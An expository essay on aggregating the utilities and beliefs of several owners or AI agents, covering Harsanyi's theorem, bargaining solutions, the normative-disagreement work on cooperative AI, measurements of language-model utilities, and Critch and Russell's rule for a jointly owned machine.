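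The proof starts from the third assumption, which makes two lotteries equally good for the group if they give every agent the same expected utility. So $W$ depends only on the list of expected utilities $(U_1, \dots, U_n)$. If a coin toss decides between lotteries $L$ and $M$, each agent's expected utility is halfway between its values for $L$ and $M$, and by the second assumption the group's is halfway too. Other odds give the corresponding weighted averages. The function that takes the list to $W$ therefore preserves weighted averages, and only weighted sums plus a constant do that. The second half of the third assumption makes the weights positive.

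For example, suppose a fourth plan, T, gives agent 1 a utility of 5 and agent 2 a utility of 0.5. Both agents are indifferent between T and a coin toss between P and R. The group must be indifferent too, so its value for T is halfway between its values for P and R.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so groups that choose P, Q or R can all satisfy its assumptions. "Equal weights" has no meaning until someone chooses the units for each agent's utilities, because multiplying an agent's utilities by 10 has the same effect as multiplying its weight by 10. The theorem also assumes that the agents assign the same probabilities, and fixed weights can fail when their beliefs differ.

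The economist Peter Diamond objected to the second assumption in 1967. If two agents would gain equally from a prize that only one can have, tossing a coin for it gives a weighted sum no higher than giving it to agent 1. Many people think the coin toss is fairer, and a group that agrees with them does not maximise expected utility in Harsanyi's sense.

### Whether the sum measures welfare

*A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (Weymark, 2012) describes this theorem and a second one by Harsanyi as arguments for "weighted utilitarian" rules. Amartya Sen had objected that the first theorem has little to do with utilitarianism, which is about total welfare. The numbers that describe an agent's choices among lotteries need not be amounts of welfare.

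Suppose the two agents are cautious about risk, and each judges a lottery by the average square root of its own welfare. Their welfare under each plan is as follows.

| | Plan P | Plan Q | Plan R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's welfare | 0 | 36 | 100 |
| Agent 2's welfare | 100 | 64 | 0 |
| Total welfare | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Total of the square roots | 10 | 14 | 10 |

The square roots are 0, 6 and 10 for agent 1 and 10, 8 and 0 for agent 2, so these are the agents from the first example, with agent 2's utilities multiplied by 10. A utilitarian would be indifferent between the plans. Q has the highest sum of utilities, because square roots favour an even distribution.

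Harsanyi's defenders can ask where the 36 and the 64 come from. If "welfare" had no exact quantitative meaning before, we can define it by what people would risk to get it, and then the sum does measure total welfare. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) considers a different reply, by John Broome and Mathias Risse. Weymark accepts that it points to a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but finds it lacking as a normative argument.

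This dispute matters less to owners who only want their agents to choose consistently and without waste. They can adopt a weighted sum without calling it welfare, though they still need to choose the weights.

### The dispute over interpersonal comparison

We could set the weights if we knew how much each agent gains. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that no observation can establish that one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. A few years later he told of a Brahmin who rejected Bentham's utilitarianism because he considered himself ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy for this view but could think of no experiment to refute it. He concluded that treating people as equally capable of satisfaction is an ethical assumption, not a scientific result.

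Harsanyi replied that people compare satisfactions all the time, for instance when they decide which of two friends would enjoy a spare ticket more. They do this by imagining themselves in each person's position, with that person's tastes. If two people behave alike in every observable way, it is arbitrary to assume a hidden difference in how much they feel. Differences in behaviour have causes, such as upbringing or physiology, and the more we know about these causes, the less the weights depend on personal judgement.

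In Harsanyi's second theorem, an impartial observer chooses a plan while imagining an equal chance of being each agent, which leads to equal weights on their utilities. But the observer must first decide whether being agent 1 under R is better than being agent 2 under P, a comparison Robbins thought impossible to test.

In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends comparing different people's utilities. He draws on the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth, whose unit was the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice. If agent 1's owner can distinguish 10 steps between P and R, and agent 2's owner can distinguish 20, we multiply agent 2's utilities by 20 and select Q.

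Harsanyi's and Edgeworth's arguments are much weaker for software than for people. Two copies of a language model with opposite instructions may be similar enough for Harsanyi's reasoning to apply, but a language model and a route planner are not. Edgeworth's method of counting noticeable steps would give more weight to a program just because it stored its utilities with more decimal places. If the agents only represent people, however, the group has to compare those people's gains, and Harsanyi's argument loses none of its strength.

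### Rules for setting the scale

A group that cannot decide how to compare its agents' utilities could use a fixed rule to set the scale. For example, it could rescale the utilities so that each agent's worst plan scores 0 and its best scores 1. Agent 1's utilities then become 0, 0.6 and 1, agent 2's stay the same, and Q has the highest total, with 1.4 compared with 1 for each of the other plans.

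This method is flawed because the range depends on plans nobody wants. Suppose someone adds plan S, which is worth −90 to agent 1 and 0 to agent 2. Nobody would choose S, because R is better for agent 1 and no worse for agent 2. But agent 1's utilities now run from −90 to 10.

| | Plan P | Plan Q | Plan R | Plan S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, rescaled | 0.90 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Agent 2, rescaled | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
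| Total | 1.90 | 1.76 | 1.00 | 0 |

The choice moves from Q to P, agent 2's favourite, so agent 2 has a reason to propose S. Banning plans that are not Pareto optimal does not help much, because if S were worth 1.01 to agent 2, it would be Pareto optimal and P would still be chosen.

Giving every agent's utilities the same variance has a similar problem. With three plans, this rule amounts to multiplying agent 2's utilities by about 9.5, so the group chooses Q. With the original plan S on the list, the multiplier is about 91, and the group chooses P.

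Measuring utilities in money avoids this problem, because the amount an owner would pay to have one plan instead of another need not depend on which other plans are on the list. Suppose agent 1's owner would pay $10,000 to have R instead of P, and $6,000 to have Q instead of P. If agent 2's owner would pay $20,000 to have P instead of R, and $16,000 to have Q instead of R, the totals are $20,000 for P, $22,000 for Q and $10,000 for R, so Q wins. But how much people will pay depends on how much they have. R would win if agent 2's owner were poorer and would pay only a fifth as much, and P would win if that owner were richer and would pay two and a half times as much.

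Owners who can compensate each other have a good reason to use money anyway. When the group moves from R to Q, agent 2's owner gains $16,000 and agent 1's owner loses $4,000, so a payment of $10,000 from agent 2's owner to agent 1's owner leaves both better off, and nobody has to judge whose gain matters more.

The Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950, requires no comparison and no money. It selects the plan that maximises

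$$(U_1 - d_1)(U_2 - d_2),$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the fallback point, the utilities the agents get if they fail to agree. The agents consider only plans that are at least as good as the fallback for both. Multiplying agent 2's utilities by 100 makes every product 100 times as large, and moving its zero changes $U_2$ and $d_2$ equally, so neither affects the choice. With a fallback of 0 for both agents, the products are 0 for P, 4.8 for Q and 0 for R. Q wins, and adding S makes no difference because agent 1 would refuse it.

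The result depends on the fallback instead. If agent 2 could get 0.9 on its own, it would refuse Q, and P would be the only plan left that neither agent refuses. If the agents could also agree on lotteries, the solution would be a 75% chance of P and a 25% chance of Q. Threats can also change the result. If agent 2 can credibly threaten to leave agent 1 with −30 if they fail to agree, the products become 30 for P, 28.8 for Q and 0 for R, so agent 2 gets its favourite plan. The group avoids comparing gains, but it gives more to agents with better alternatives or more damaging threats.

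Two other rules start from the same fallback point. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both agents the same share of the largest gain each could get. In the example, with a fallback of 0, it selects a lottery with a 5/6 chance of Q and a 1/6 chance of R, which gives each agent two thirds of its maximum. The egalitarian rule makes the gains themselves as equal as possible, so its choice depends on the units. Scaling up one agent's utilities makes the rule favor the other agent, which is the opposite of the effect on the sum. With the original numbers, the rule selects a lottery with an 84% chance of P. If we multiply agent 2's utilities by 100, agent 2 looks much better off, and the rule selects a lottery with an 88% chance of R.

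### When cooperative agents use different welfare functions

The owners of two agents could each choose one of these rules in good faith and still choose different ones. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when companies train agents separately and the agents meet only after deployment. In its simplest game, two agents choose between concerts B and S, and receive a payoff only if they choose the same one.

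| | Agent 2 chooses B | Agent 2 chooses S |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Agent 1 chooses S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

B has the higher total, 5 compared with 4, but S is better for the worse-off agent, who gets 2 instead of 1. Choosing between B and S with a coin toss that both agents can see gives them 3 and 1.5 on average and maximises the Nash product. An agent that maximises the total will choose B and an egalitarian agent will choose S, so if they play each other, both get nothing. This happens even though neither is selfish and each would cooperate perfectly with a copy of itself.

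Stastny and colleagues trained agents on repeated versions of this game and on a harder one in which two players collect coins on a grid. Some coins require both players to act together and yield the highest total reward, but they benefit one player more. Each player can also take certain coins alone. Agents that maximise the total always pursue the joint coins. Agents with an inequality-averse welfare function, which subtracts a penalty for unequal rewards, let the disadvantaged player take some coins alone. All the agents punished a partner that seemed to deviate from the cooperative plan. A score of 0 means cooperation failed completely, and 1 means the result was the best possible by at least one of the two welfare functions.

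| First agent | Second agent maximises the total | Second agent is inequality-averse | Second agent accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequality-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Agents did well when they had the same welfare function. When their functions differed, they scored 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which agent had which. Presumably the low score comes from the pairing in which each agent's function favours itself. One agent then takes coins it considers fair to take, and the other punishes this as cheating. In the other pairing, each agent is willing to concede.

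This kind of disagreement can arise even if nobody specifies a welfare function. Stastny and colleagues also trained agents with a method in which each agent considers how its moves will affect what the other learns. In the prisoner's dilemma, where there is only one obvious way to cooperate, agents from separate training runs cooperated with each other. In the concert game, some runs settled on B and others on S, and agents from different runs failed to coordinate.

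The flexible agents, shown in the last row and column of the table, can follow either welfare function. They start with one, and if the partner seems to be following the other, they pick again at random. They punish only behaviour that fits neither. Making the first agent flexible raised the worst score from 0.12 to 0.91, and making the second flexible raised it to 0.69. In the concert game, the two agents failed to coordinate only when they had no welfare function in common.

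But a partner can exploit this flexibility, because an agent that accepts either function will end up following whichever one its partner insists on. Stastny and colleagues argue that some loss is unavoidable for agents that cannot be exploited. Suppose agent 1 insists on B and agent 2 insists on S, and each was trained to an equilibrium, in which neither agent could gain by changing its behaviour alone. Then agent 1 cannot average more than 2 per round. Otherwise, an agent 1 trained for S would have gained by insisting on B instead. For the same reason, agent 2 cannot average more than 1.

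They state the same limit for the opposite pairing, in which agent 1 aims for S and agent 2 for B, but it does not hold there. Agent 1 could start with S and switch permanently to B if agent 2 plays B. This strategy is still in equilibrium with a partner that always plays S. If the partner always plays B, the two agents get 4 and 1 from the second round on. So the unavoidable loss arises when each agent insists on the rule that favours it.

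Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a more modest remedy in 2021 for owners who cannot agree on a rule. The owners tell their agents to bargain as they otherwise would, but to replace the most harmful outcomes with less harmful ones that the agents treat as equivalent. Both owners then do at least as well as they would have without these instructions, however the bargaining goes.

### Agreeing on a welfare function before deployment

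Before they deploy their agents, the owners could avoid the conflict by agreeing on a welfare function and on how the agents will punish deviations from it. Each owner would then know that its agent does best by following the agreement as long as the others do.

A shared welfare function is not enough, because there may be several ways to maximise it. Suppose the owners of the two concertgoers agree on the Nash product. Their agents could maximise it by alternating between B and S. But if one owner trains its agent to start with B and the other to start with S, the agents will miss each other in every round. The owners therefore also have to agree on the details of the plan. When the agents have private information, the owners also need to agree on probabilities for what each agent might know. A narrower agreement may be more realistic, such as one that covers only the procedure for disputes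 with very high stakes.

The owners may also bargain over which welfare function to use. The first owner gets 4 if they maximise the total and 2 if they follow the egalitarian rule, so it will prefer to maximise the total. But if the owners agree early enough, neither may know which role its agent will have. An owner with an equal chance of either role expects 2.5 from maximising the total, 2.25 from the coin toss and 2 from the egalitarian rule. Both owners would then choose to maximise the total, as Harsanyi's impartial observer would. This requires no interpersonal comparison, because each owner compares only its own payoffs in the two roles. A company that expects to be in the weaker position most of the time would not accept this argument.

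Stastny and colleagues assume that each agent knows the other's payoffs. In practice, the owners would have to find a way to measure these payoffs, and an owner whose utilities are added to others' has a reason to report them in large units.

### Measuring the utilities of language models

Since 2025, researchers have tried to measure the utilities of language models from their choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked which they would prefer. They repeated each question in both orders and fitted a formula in which every outcome $x$ has an average utility $\mu_x$ and some random noise with variance $\sigma_x^2$. How often a model prefers $x$ to $y$ then depends on the gap between the two averages, divided by the combined noise $s$:

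$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{s}\right), \qquad s^2 = \sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2.$$

The function $\Phi$ converts the ratio into a probability (50% for a ratio of 0 and 84% for a ratio of 1).

The formula fitted larger models better. The largest preferred $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$ in less than 1% of the cases tested. Larger models' utilities for lotteries were also closer to the average utility of the prizes, as Harsanyi's first assumption requires. When they answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, they named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. More capable models also had more similar utilities, perhaps because they learned from much of the same text. Agents with similar utilities would have less to bargain over, unless their owners want different things.

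These utilities still have no common unit, because multiplying every $\mu$ and every $\sigma$ by 10 leaves the formula's probabilities unchanged. We could use the noise as the unit by setting every $\sigma$ to 1, so that a difference of 1 in utility means the model picks the better outcome 76% of the time. This unit is close to Edgeworth's smallest noticeable increase. It would give more weight to models that answer more consistently, since halving a model's noise would double its utilities and so its influence on the total, even if the model cared no more about the outcome.

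Mazeika and colleagues report that the utilities were stable when they changed the language, the wording or the labels of the options. They measured stability by correlation, which is suitable for checking an agent's own preferences but is unaffected by a change of unit. If all of a model's utilities doubled in French, their correlation with its English utilities would still be perfect.

The trade-offs a model makes don't depend on the unit used to measure its utility, but they can change with how the question is asked. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o (2024) would trade about 10 American lives for one Japanese life. A reader who reran a version of the experiment got a ratio of 6.2, which fell to 1.7 when each option also stated who would die. Mazeika replied that the two wordings describe different states of the world, and that the ratios moved much closer to 1 when the model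 could reason before answering. A group that wanted to use such utilities would therefore first have to decide how to word the questions and how much the model should reason.

Forcing a model to choose also hides cases in which it has no clear preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) offered 24 models the additional answers "equal preference" and "depends", and they chose one of these between 48.2% and 100% of the time when asked for their preferences. Mazeika and colleagues can detect indifference, because an indifferent model often picks whichever option comes first, and averaging over both orders then gives 50%. But a model that answers "depends" may have a strong preference once it knows the circumstances, and a single number for each outcome cannot represent that.

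Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models' preferences stay consistent as an outcome improves. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A coherent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one. When all seven versions were compared with the same other outcome, GPT-5.4 kept this order in only 41.3% of cases, or 58.6% when it could reason first. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54.1% and 74.3%, so larger models were not always more coherent. The test is strict, since one small dip across the seven versions counts as a failure, and the percentages do not measure how large the errors were. But the results show that a good fit to a fixed list of outcomes is weak evidence about outcomes not on it.

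*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) draws a similar distinction for investment choices. The models rarely preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, and they responded sensibly to risk and return, but economically irrelevant features of the question also affected their choices.

Fitted utilities may not motivate a model either. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges preferred the work done for an outcome the model ranked highly over work for one it ranked low in 51.2% of cases, indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to do their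 best, by contrast, produced the better work 76.8% of the time. A group that maximised the sum of these fitted utilities might therefore be maximising something its agents do not pursue in their work.

An agent that represents a person has to estimate that person's utilities from what the person has told it. Expressing the utilities in dollars would put them on a common scale if the dollar values were consistent. For example, if an agent values a laptop at $900 and a tablet at $500 on its owner's behalf, it should accept $400 to take the tablet instead of the laptop. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) applies this kind of test to judgements that language models make for a person described to them, and finds that the judgements fail it. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) describes cases in which such estimates fail completely. Llama 3.2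 3B always chose the first option. Gemini 3.1 Pro, when asked to answer as a student, chose by price alone, so its choices gave no sign that the student would pay anything for a better room.

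## One machine for two owners with different beliefs

Two owners who have agreed on how to weigh their utilities may still disagree about the facts. Harsanyi's theorem, the main argument for adding utilities with fixed weights, assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) drop this assumption and work out what a jointly owned machine should do when its owners' beliefs differ.

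### A bet on the colour of a cake

Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. A whole cake is worth 30 to each of them, half a cake 20, and no cake 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, Bob is 90% sure that it will be green, and each knows what the other thinks. They have to instruct the robot before anyone sees the cake.

| Plan | Alice expects | Bob expects |
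|---|---|---|
| Split the cake | 20 | 20 |
| Whole cake to Alice if it is red, to Bob if it is green | 0.9 × 30 = 27 | 0.9 × 30 = 27 |

Both prefer the second plan, which is a bet on the colour. If they disagreed less, with each only 60% sure, the bet would be worth 18 to each of them, and they would rather split the cake.

### How the weights change

A plan specifies what the machine does after each possible observation. Critch and Russell assume that the machine can also choose between plans at random. The Pareto-optimal plans are then the ones that maximise

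$$w_1E_1(U_1) + w_2E_2(U_2)$$

for some positive weights, where each owner's expected utility comes from that owner's own beliefs. We can see why by drawing each plan as a point, with Alice's expectation on one axis and Bob's on the other. Random choices between plans fill in the straight lines between the points. Every point on the upper right edge of the resulting shape is the furthest point in some direction, and the weights describe that direction.

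An expectation is a sum over the possible observations $o$. If the plan takes action $a_o$ after observation $o$, the quantity to maximise is

$$\sum_o \Big[w_1P_1(o)\,E_1(U_1\mid o,a_o) + w_2P_2(o)\,E_2(U_2\mid o,a_o)\Big].$$

Each bracket contains the machine's immediate action for only one observation, so once its later actions are fixed, the machine can maximise each bracket separately. This gives Critch and Russell's rule, under which the machine evaluates each owner's prospects using that owner's beliefs and multiplies each owner's weight by the probability that owner had assigned to what the machine observed.

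Suppose Alice and Bob each start with a weight of 1 and the cake turns out to be red. Alice's weight becomes 0.9 and Bob's becomes 0.1.

| Action after seeing a red cake | Alice's part | Bob's part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cake to Alice | 0.9 × 30 = 27 | 0 | 27 |
| Split | 0.9 × 20 = 18 | 0.1 × 20 = 2 | 20 |
| Whole cake to Bob | 0 | 0.1 × 30 = 3 | 3 |

Alice gets the cake unless it is green, in which case the weights are reversed and Bob gets it. The robot carries out the same bet with unequal starting weights, as long as neither is more than 4.5 times the other.

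A robot that applies fixed weights after it has seen the cake cannot carry out this bet, because it already knows the colour and the owners' earlier predictions no longer affect its choice. If Alice's weight is $r$ and Bob's is $1-r$, giving Alice the whole cake scores $30r$, splitting it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores $30(1-r)$. Alice gets every cake if $r$ is above 2/3, Bob gets every cake if it is below 1/3, and in between the robot always splits. At exactly 2/3, the robot could break the tie by giving Alice the whole cake when it is red and splitting it when it is green. But Bob would never get more than half, so he would expect at most 20 instead of 27.

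When the machine makes many observations, the factors multiply. If one owner gives a probability of 0.6 to each of ten events that occur and the other gives 0.5, the first owner's relative weight grows by a factor of $1.2^{10}$, or about 6.2. An owner who gave an event zero probability loses all influence if it happens. If the owners have the same beliefs, their weights are always multiplied by the same factor, so their relative weights stay fixed, as Harsanyi's do.

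The calculation has the same form as Bayes' rule. The machine acts like a single decision maker who is unsure whether Alice or Bob is right about everything, including what is worth pursuing. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, calls this link between facts and values a fiction. A cake's colour is no evidence about whether Alice's wishes matter more than Bob's. The machine favours Alice after seeing a red cake only because both owners wanted that arrangement beforehand.

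### Why separate averages conflict with unanimity

A more obvious method is to combine the owners' beliefs into one set of probabilities, combine their utilities into one welfare function, and maximise its expected value. If Alice and Bob average their beliefs, the probability of red is 0.5. If they add their utilities, the bet has a total utility of 30 whatever the colour, and the split has a total of 40. The robot therefore splits the cake, although both owners prefer the bet.

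Unequal weights can fix this case but not every case. Suppose the group thinks red is 90% likely, as Alice does, and gives her utility a weight of 0.9 and Bob's a weight of 0.1. It now values the bet at 24.6 and the split at 20, so it accepts the bet. In a modified bet, Alice has a 20% chance of getting the whole cake if it is red, and Bob has an 80% chance of getting the whole cake if it is green. Otherwise they split it. Alice expects 20.2 and Bob expects 26.8, so both prefer this bet to the split, but the group values it at 19.9 and refuses.

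Several theorems show that the problem is general. *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) assumes that a group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on its members' values. The rule for beliefs must keep any belief that all members share, and the group's decisions must be Pareto optimal. Only a dictatorial rule for beliefs, which always adopts the beliefs of one particular member, meets these requirements.

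In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, Mongin (1995) considers a single group whose members have fixed preferences. He assumes that the members and the group all satisfy Leonard Savage's axioms, which imply that they maximise expected utility with their own probabilities. He does not assume separate rules for beliefs and values. If the members' beliefs and utilities are varied enough, a group that follows every unanimous strict preference has to copy one member's preferences. If the group must also prefer an option whenever it is better for one member and worse for none, no group preference can meet all the conditions.

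Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish had published a result in 1989 that Mongin, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, describes as a two-person version of his own. It shows that if two people differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, no compromise between them can both maximise expected utility and respect their shared preferences.

The conflict is easy to see in the case of two members. Suppose the group has one probability $p_0(s)$ for each state $s$ and one utility function $u_0$. If it is indifferent whenever both members are, the argument behind Harsanyi's theorem makes its expected utility a weighted sum of theirs. With weights $a_1$ and $a_2$, the two sides have to match in every state:

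$$p_0(s)\,u_0 = a_1p_1(s)\,u_1 + a_2p_2(s)\,u_2,$$

apart from constants that affect no choice. For the cake with equal weights, the right-hand side counts Alice's utility nine times as much as Bob's if the cake is red, and a ninth as much if it is green. But $u_0$ is a single function, so it has to weigh Alice against Bob in the same way for both colours. That is possible only if the two have the same probabilities, if their utility functions are the same apart from scale and sign, or if one of the weights is zero. If Bob's weight is zero, the group has simply adopted Alice's beliefs and utilities.

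Critch and Russell's machine maximises the right-hand side directly. It can respect every unanimous preference because the value it places on cake for Alice depends on the cake's colour. Mongin shows in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* that the impossibility disappears if the group's utility can depend on the state in this way, but then we can no longer infer the group's beliefs from its choices. The robot acts like someone who is 50% sure of red and favours Alice nine to one if the cake is red, but it also acts like someone who is 90% sure of red and cares less about everything that happens in that case. *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1991) finds that if a state-dependent utility function is constrained so that it can be told apart from beliefs, two people can compromise only under very restrictive conditions.

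Mongin's theorem does not apply to some larger groups. Suppose Alice brings a friend who wants Alice to get the cake but has the opposite belief about its colour, and Bob brings a friend who differs from him in the same way. The group now contains every combination of the two beliefs and the two sets of wishes. If it averages the probabilities and adds the utilities, its expected utility is proportional to the sum of the four members' own expected utilities, so it respects every unanimous preference. The members no longer all favour the bet, because Alice's friend thinks Alice will probably lose. The theorem does not cover this group because its members' beliefs and utilities are not varied enough in the mathematical sense Mongin requires.

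### Agreement for opposite reasons

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) argues that a group need not follow a unanimous preference that exists only because its members have different beliefs. In its example, two gentlemen have agreed to fight a duel, though either can still back out. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to no duel and −5 to losing, which is fatal, so each prefers to fight if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6. Both want to fight because each puts his own chance at 85% or more. But their utilities add up to −4 whoever wins, and if they had similar beliefs, at least one of them would back out.

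Mongin's *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015) calls this kind of agreement spurious. His example is a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some want the old way of life to end and expect the bridge to end it. Others want to keep the old way of life and expect the bridge to add only a little convenience. Mongin argues that an organisation deciding whether to pay for the bridge should not treat this agreement as a reason to build it, because a preference needs reasons to carry weight and here the reasons contradict each other.

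Spurious agreements are common. Mongin shows that if two people rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways and disagree about the probability of at least one event, Savage's axioms guarantee a bet that both would accept. The impossibility proofs also depend on spurious agreements, because each proof applies the unanimity requirement to at least one.

Gilboa and colleagues therefore restrict the requirement. When all members are indifferent between two options, the group must be indifferent too, but only if the members agree on the probability of every outcome of those options. They prove that this condition holds exactly when the group's probabilities are a weighted sum of the members' probabilities and its utilities are a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The weights on the probabilities add up to 1, and further conditions rule out negative weights, which makes the group's probabilities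 a weighted average of the members'.

The result for utilities follows from Harsanyi's theorem, since options with agreed probabilities are the lotteries it covers. The proof for beliefs begins with an event that every member thinks is 50% likely. Every member is therefore indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning it if the event doesn't. The group must be indifferent too, so it also gives the event a probability of 50%. The rest of the proof extends this to events on which the members disagree.

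In the cake example, equal weights lead this group to split the cake. Both owners prefer the bet, but that doesn't count because they disagree about the probability that Alice will get the whole cake. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that the group cannot justify the duel by pointing to the gentlemen's agreement, not that the gentlemen shouldn't fight. Likewise, Alice and Bob could still bet privately.

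### Averages that survive new evidence

Groups that take ordinary averages of their members' beliefs have a different problem. They may plan what to do if they learn something, then refuse to follow the plan when they learn it. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) demonstrates this with a variant of the duel. Gentleman 1 still values winning at 1 and losing at −5, but gentleman 2 values winning at 1 and losing at 0. Gentleman 1 wins if he is stronger, and gentleman 2 wins if he is stronger or has a better weapon. The group then learns that gentleman 2 does not have a better weapon.

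| | 1 is stronger | 2 is stronger | 2 has a better weapon | Odds that 1 rather than 2 is stronger, before | The same odds, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentleman 1 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 17 | 17 |
| Gentleman 2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary average | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 5 | 2.6 |
| Geometric average | 0.504 | 0.122 | 0.374 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The group's average utility is 0.5 if gentleman 1 wins and −2 if gentleman 2 wins, so it prefers a duel when the odds that gentleman 1 wins are above 4 to 1. If the group takes the ordinary average of the two gentlemen's beliefs, it plans to go ahead if it learns that there is no better weapon, because the odds would then be 5 to 1. But when the group learns this and each gentleman correctly updates his own beliefs, the new average gives odds of only 2.6 to 1, and the group calls off the duel. Someone who knows about such reversals could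 exploit the group by offering it bets before and after the news.

Dietrich's alternative is to combine the beliefs geometrically. The group's probability for each state is proportional to

$$p_1(s)^{b_1}\,p_2(s)^{b_2}\cdots p_n(s)^{b_n},$$

where the exponents are not negative and add up to 1. The table uses an exponent of 1/2 for each gentleman. Ruling out a state does not change anyone's odds between the remaining states, so it does not change the geometric average of those odds either. Here that average is $\sqrt{17 \times 1}$, or about 4.1, before and after the news. The group planned to fight in this case and still wants to.

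Dietrich proves that when there are at least three states, a group always updates consistently only if it combines its members' utilities by a weighted sum and their beliefs geometrically. The proof assumes that the group's preferences change smoothly with its members' preferences, and that when members with identical beliefs are all indifferent between two options, the group is too.

This last requirement is weaker than that of Gilboa and colleagues, as an example shows. Suppose two owners agree that a tunnel is open with probability 0.5 but disagree about why it might be closed. One gives 0.4 to a flood and 0.1 to a fire, and the other reverses these numbers. The geometric average gives the tunnel a probability of 5/9, or about 0.56, of being open, although both owners said 0.5. If the group had listed only "open" and "closed", the geometric average would have been 0.5. An ordinary average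 gives 0.5 however finely the group divides the possibilities.

Dietrich replies that people's own probabilities also change when someone gives them a finer list of possibilities, so ordinary averages are not stable in practice either. Dietrich also replies that a shared probability may be spurious. Everyone may believe that leaving a union will harm the economy, some because they think the government's advisers said so and were right, and others because they think the advisers denied it and were wrong. But owners can also agree on a probability for good reasons, and geometric averaging may override that agreement too. An owner who gives a state zero probability also makes the group's probability for it zero, unless that owner's exponent is zero.

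Neither kind of average would lead Alice and Bob's robot to bet. Both averages put the probability of red at 0.5, and with equal weights on the two owners' utilities, the robot splits the cake.

### Whether a bet makes the owners better off

Alice and Bob each expect 27 from the bet, which makes 54 in total, but no division of the cake is worth more than 40. When the robot settles the bet, one owner gets 30 and the other gets nothing. Compared with splitting the cake, the winner gains 10 and the loser loses 20. If we can compare their utilities, the bet lowers total welfare from 40 to 30 whatever the cake's colour. Mongin makes the general point that a change everyone prefers does not necessarily improve anyone's welfare.

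The loss arises because half a cake is worth more than half as much as a whole one. If half a cake were worth 15, the total would be 30 with or without the bet, and the bet would only decide who gets the cake. A bet on something that affects no other decision can raise the total only if an uneven division is worth more than an even one.

One way to recognise such bets is to ask whether any single belief could make everyone want them. Dietrich mentions a condition of this kind that Itzhak Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and David Schmeidler proposed in 2014. Alice wants the bet only if the probability of red is above 2/3, and Bob only if it is below 1/3, so no single belief would make both accept. The same is true of the duel.

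Changing the weights can still be useful when the owners' beliefs matter for what the machine should do. Suppose two owners want the same thing for their convoy, but one thinks the bridge is open on 80% of mornings and the other thinks 20%. After three mornings with the bridge open, the first owner's relative weight has grown by a factor of $4^3 = 64$, and the machine plans almost entirely with that owner's estimate. If the estimate is right, both owners benefit. When the owners share a goal, Critch and Russell's rule amounts to learning whose model of the world predicts better. When their goals conflict, the rule also moves resources to the better predictor.

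A bet may also persuade owners to share a machine when they would otherwise compete. Critch and Russell have in mind nations that might neglect safety in a race to build separate AI systems. Suppose Alice and Bob could each try to seize the whole cake, and each is 80% sure of succeeding. Each expects 24 from the fight, so they would refuse to split the cake but would accept the bet. If fighting would ruin part of the cake, the bet leaves them more cake in total. The bet is then attractive partly because it replaces a more destructive gamble that also rests on contradictory beliefs.

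### What remains after the owners share their evidence

The case for the bet depends on Alice and Bob having already learned what they can from each other. Critch and Russell require each owner's initial beliefs to be common knowledge, and they call the result a persistent disagreement, in which neither owner wants to revise their beliefs further. By Aumann's theorem, owners with a common prior could not disagree in this way. Suppose both start at even odds between red and green, Alice has a report of red, Bob has an independent report of green, and each report is right 90% of the time. Once they share the reports, both are back at 50% and prefer to split the cake.

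The prospect of a bet gives owners a reason not to share what they know. If Alice has secretly seen that the cake is red, she can tell Bob and get half of it, worth 20 to her, or keep quiet, bet and get 30. Critch suggests that an owner might give up some weight in exchange for the other's information, but leaves the design of such a trade to future work.

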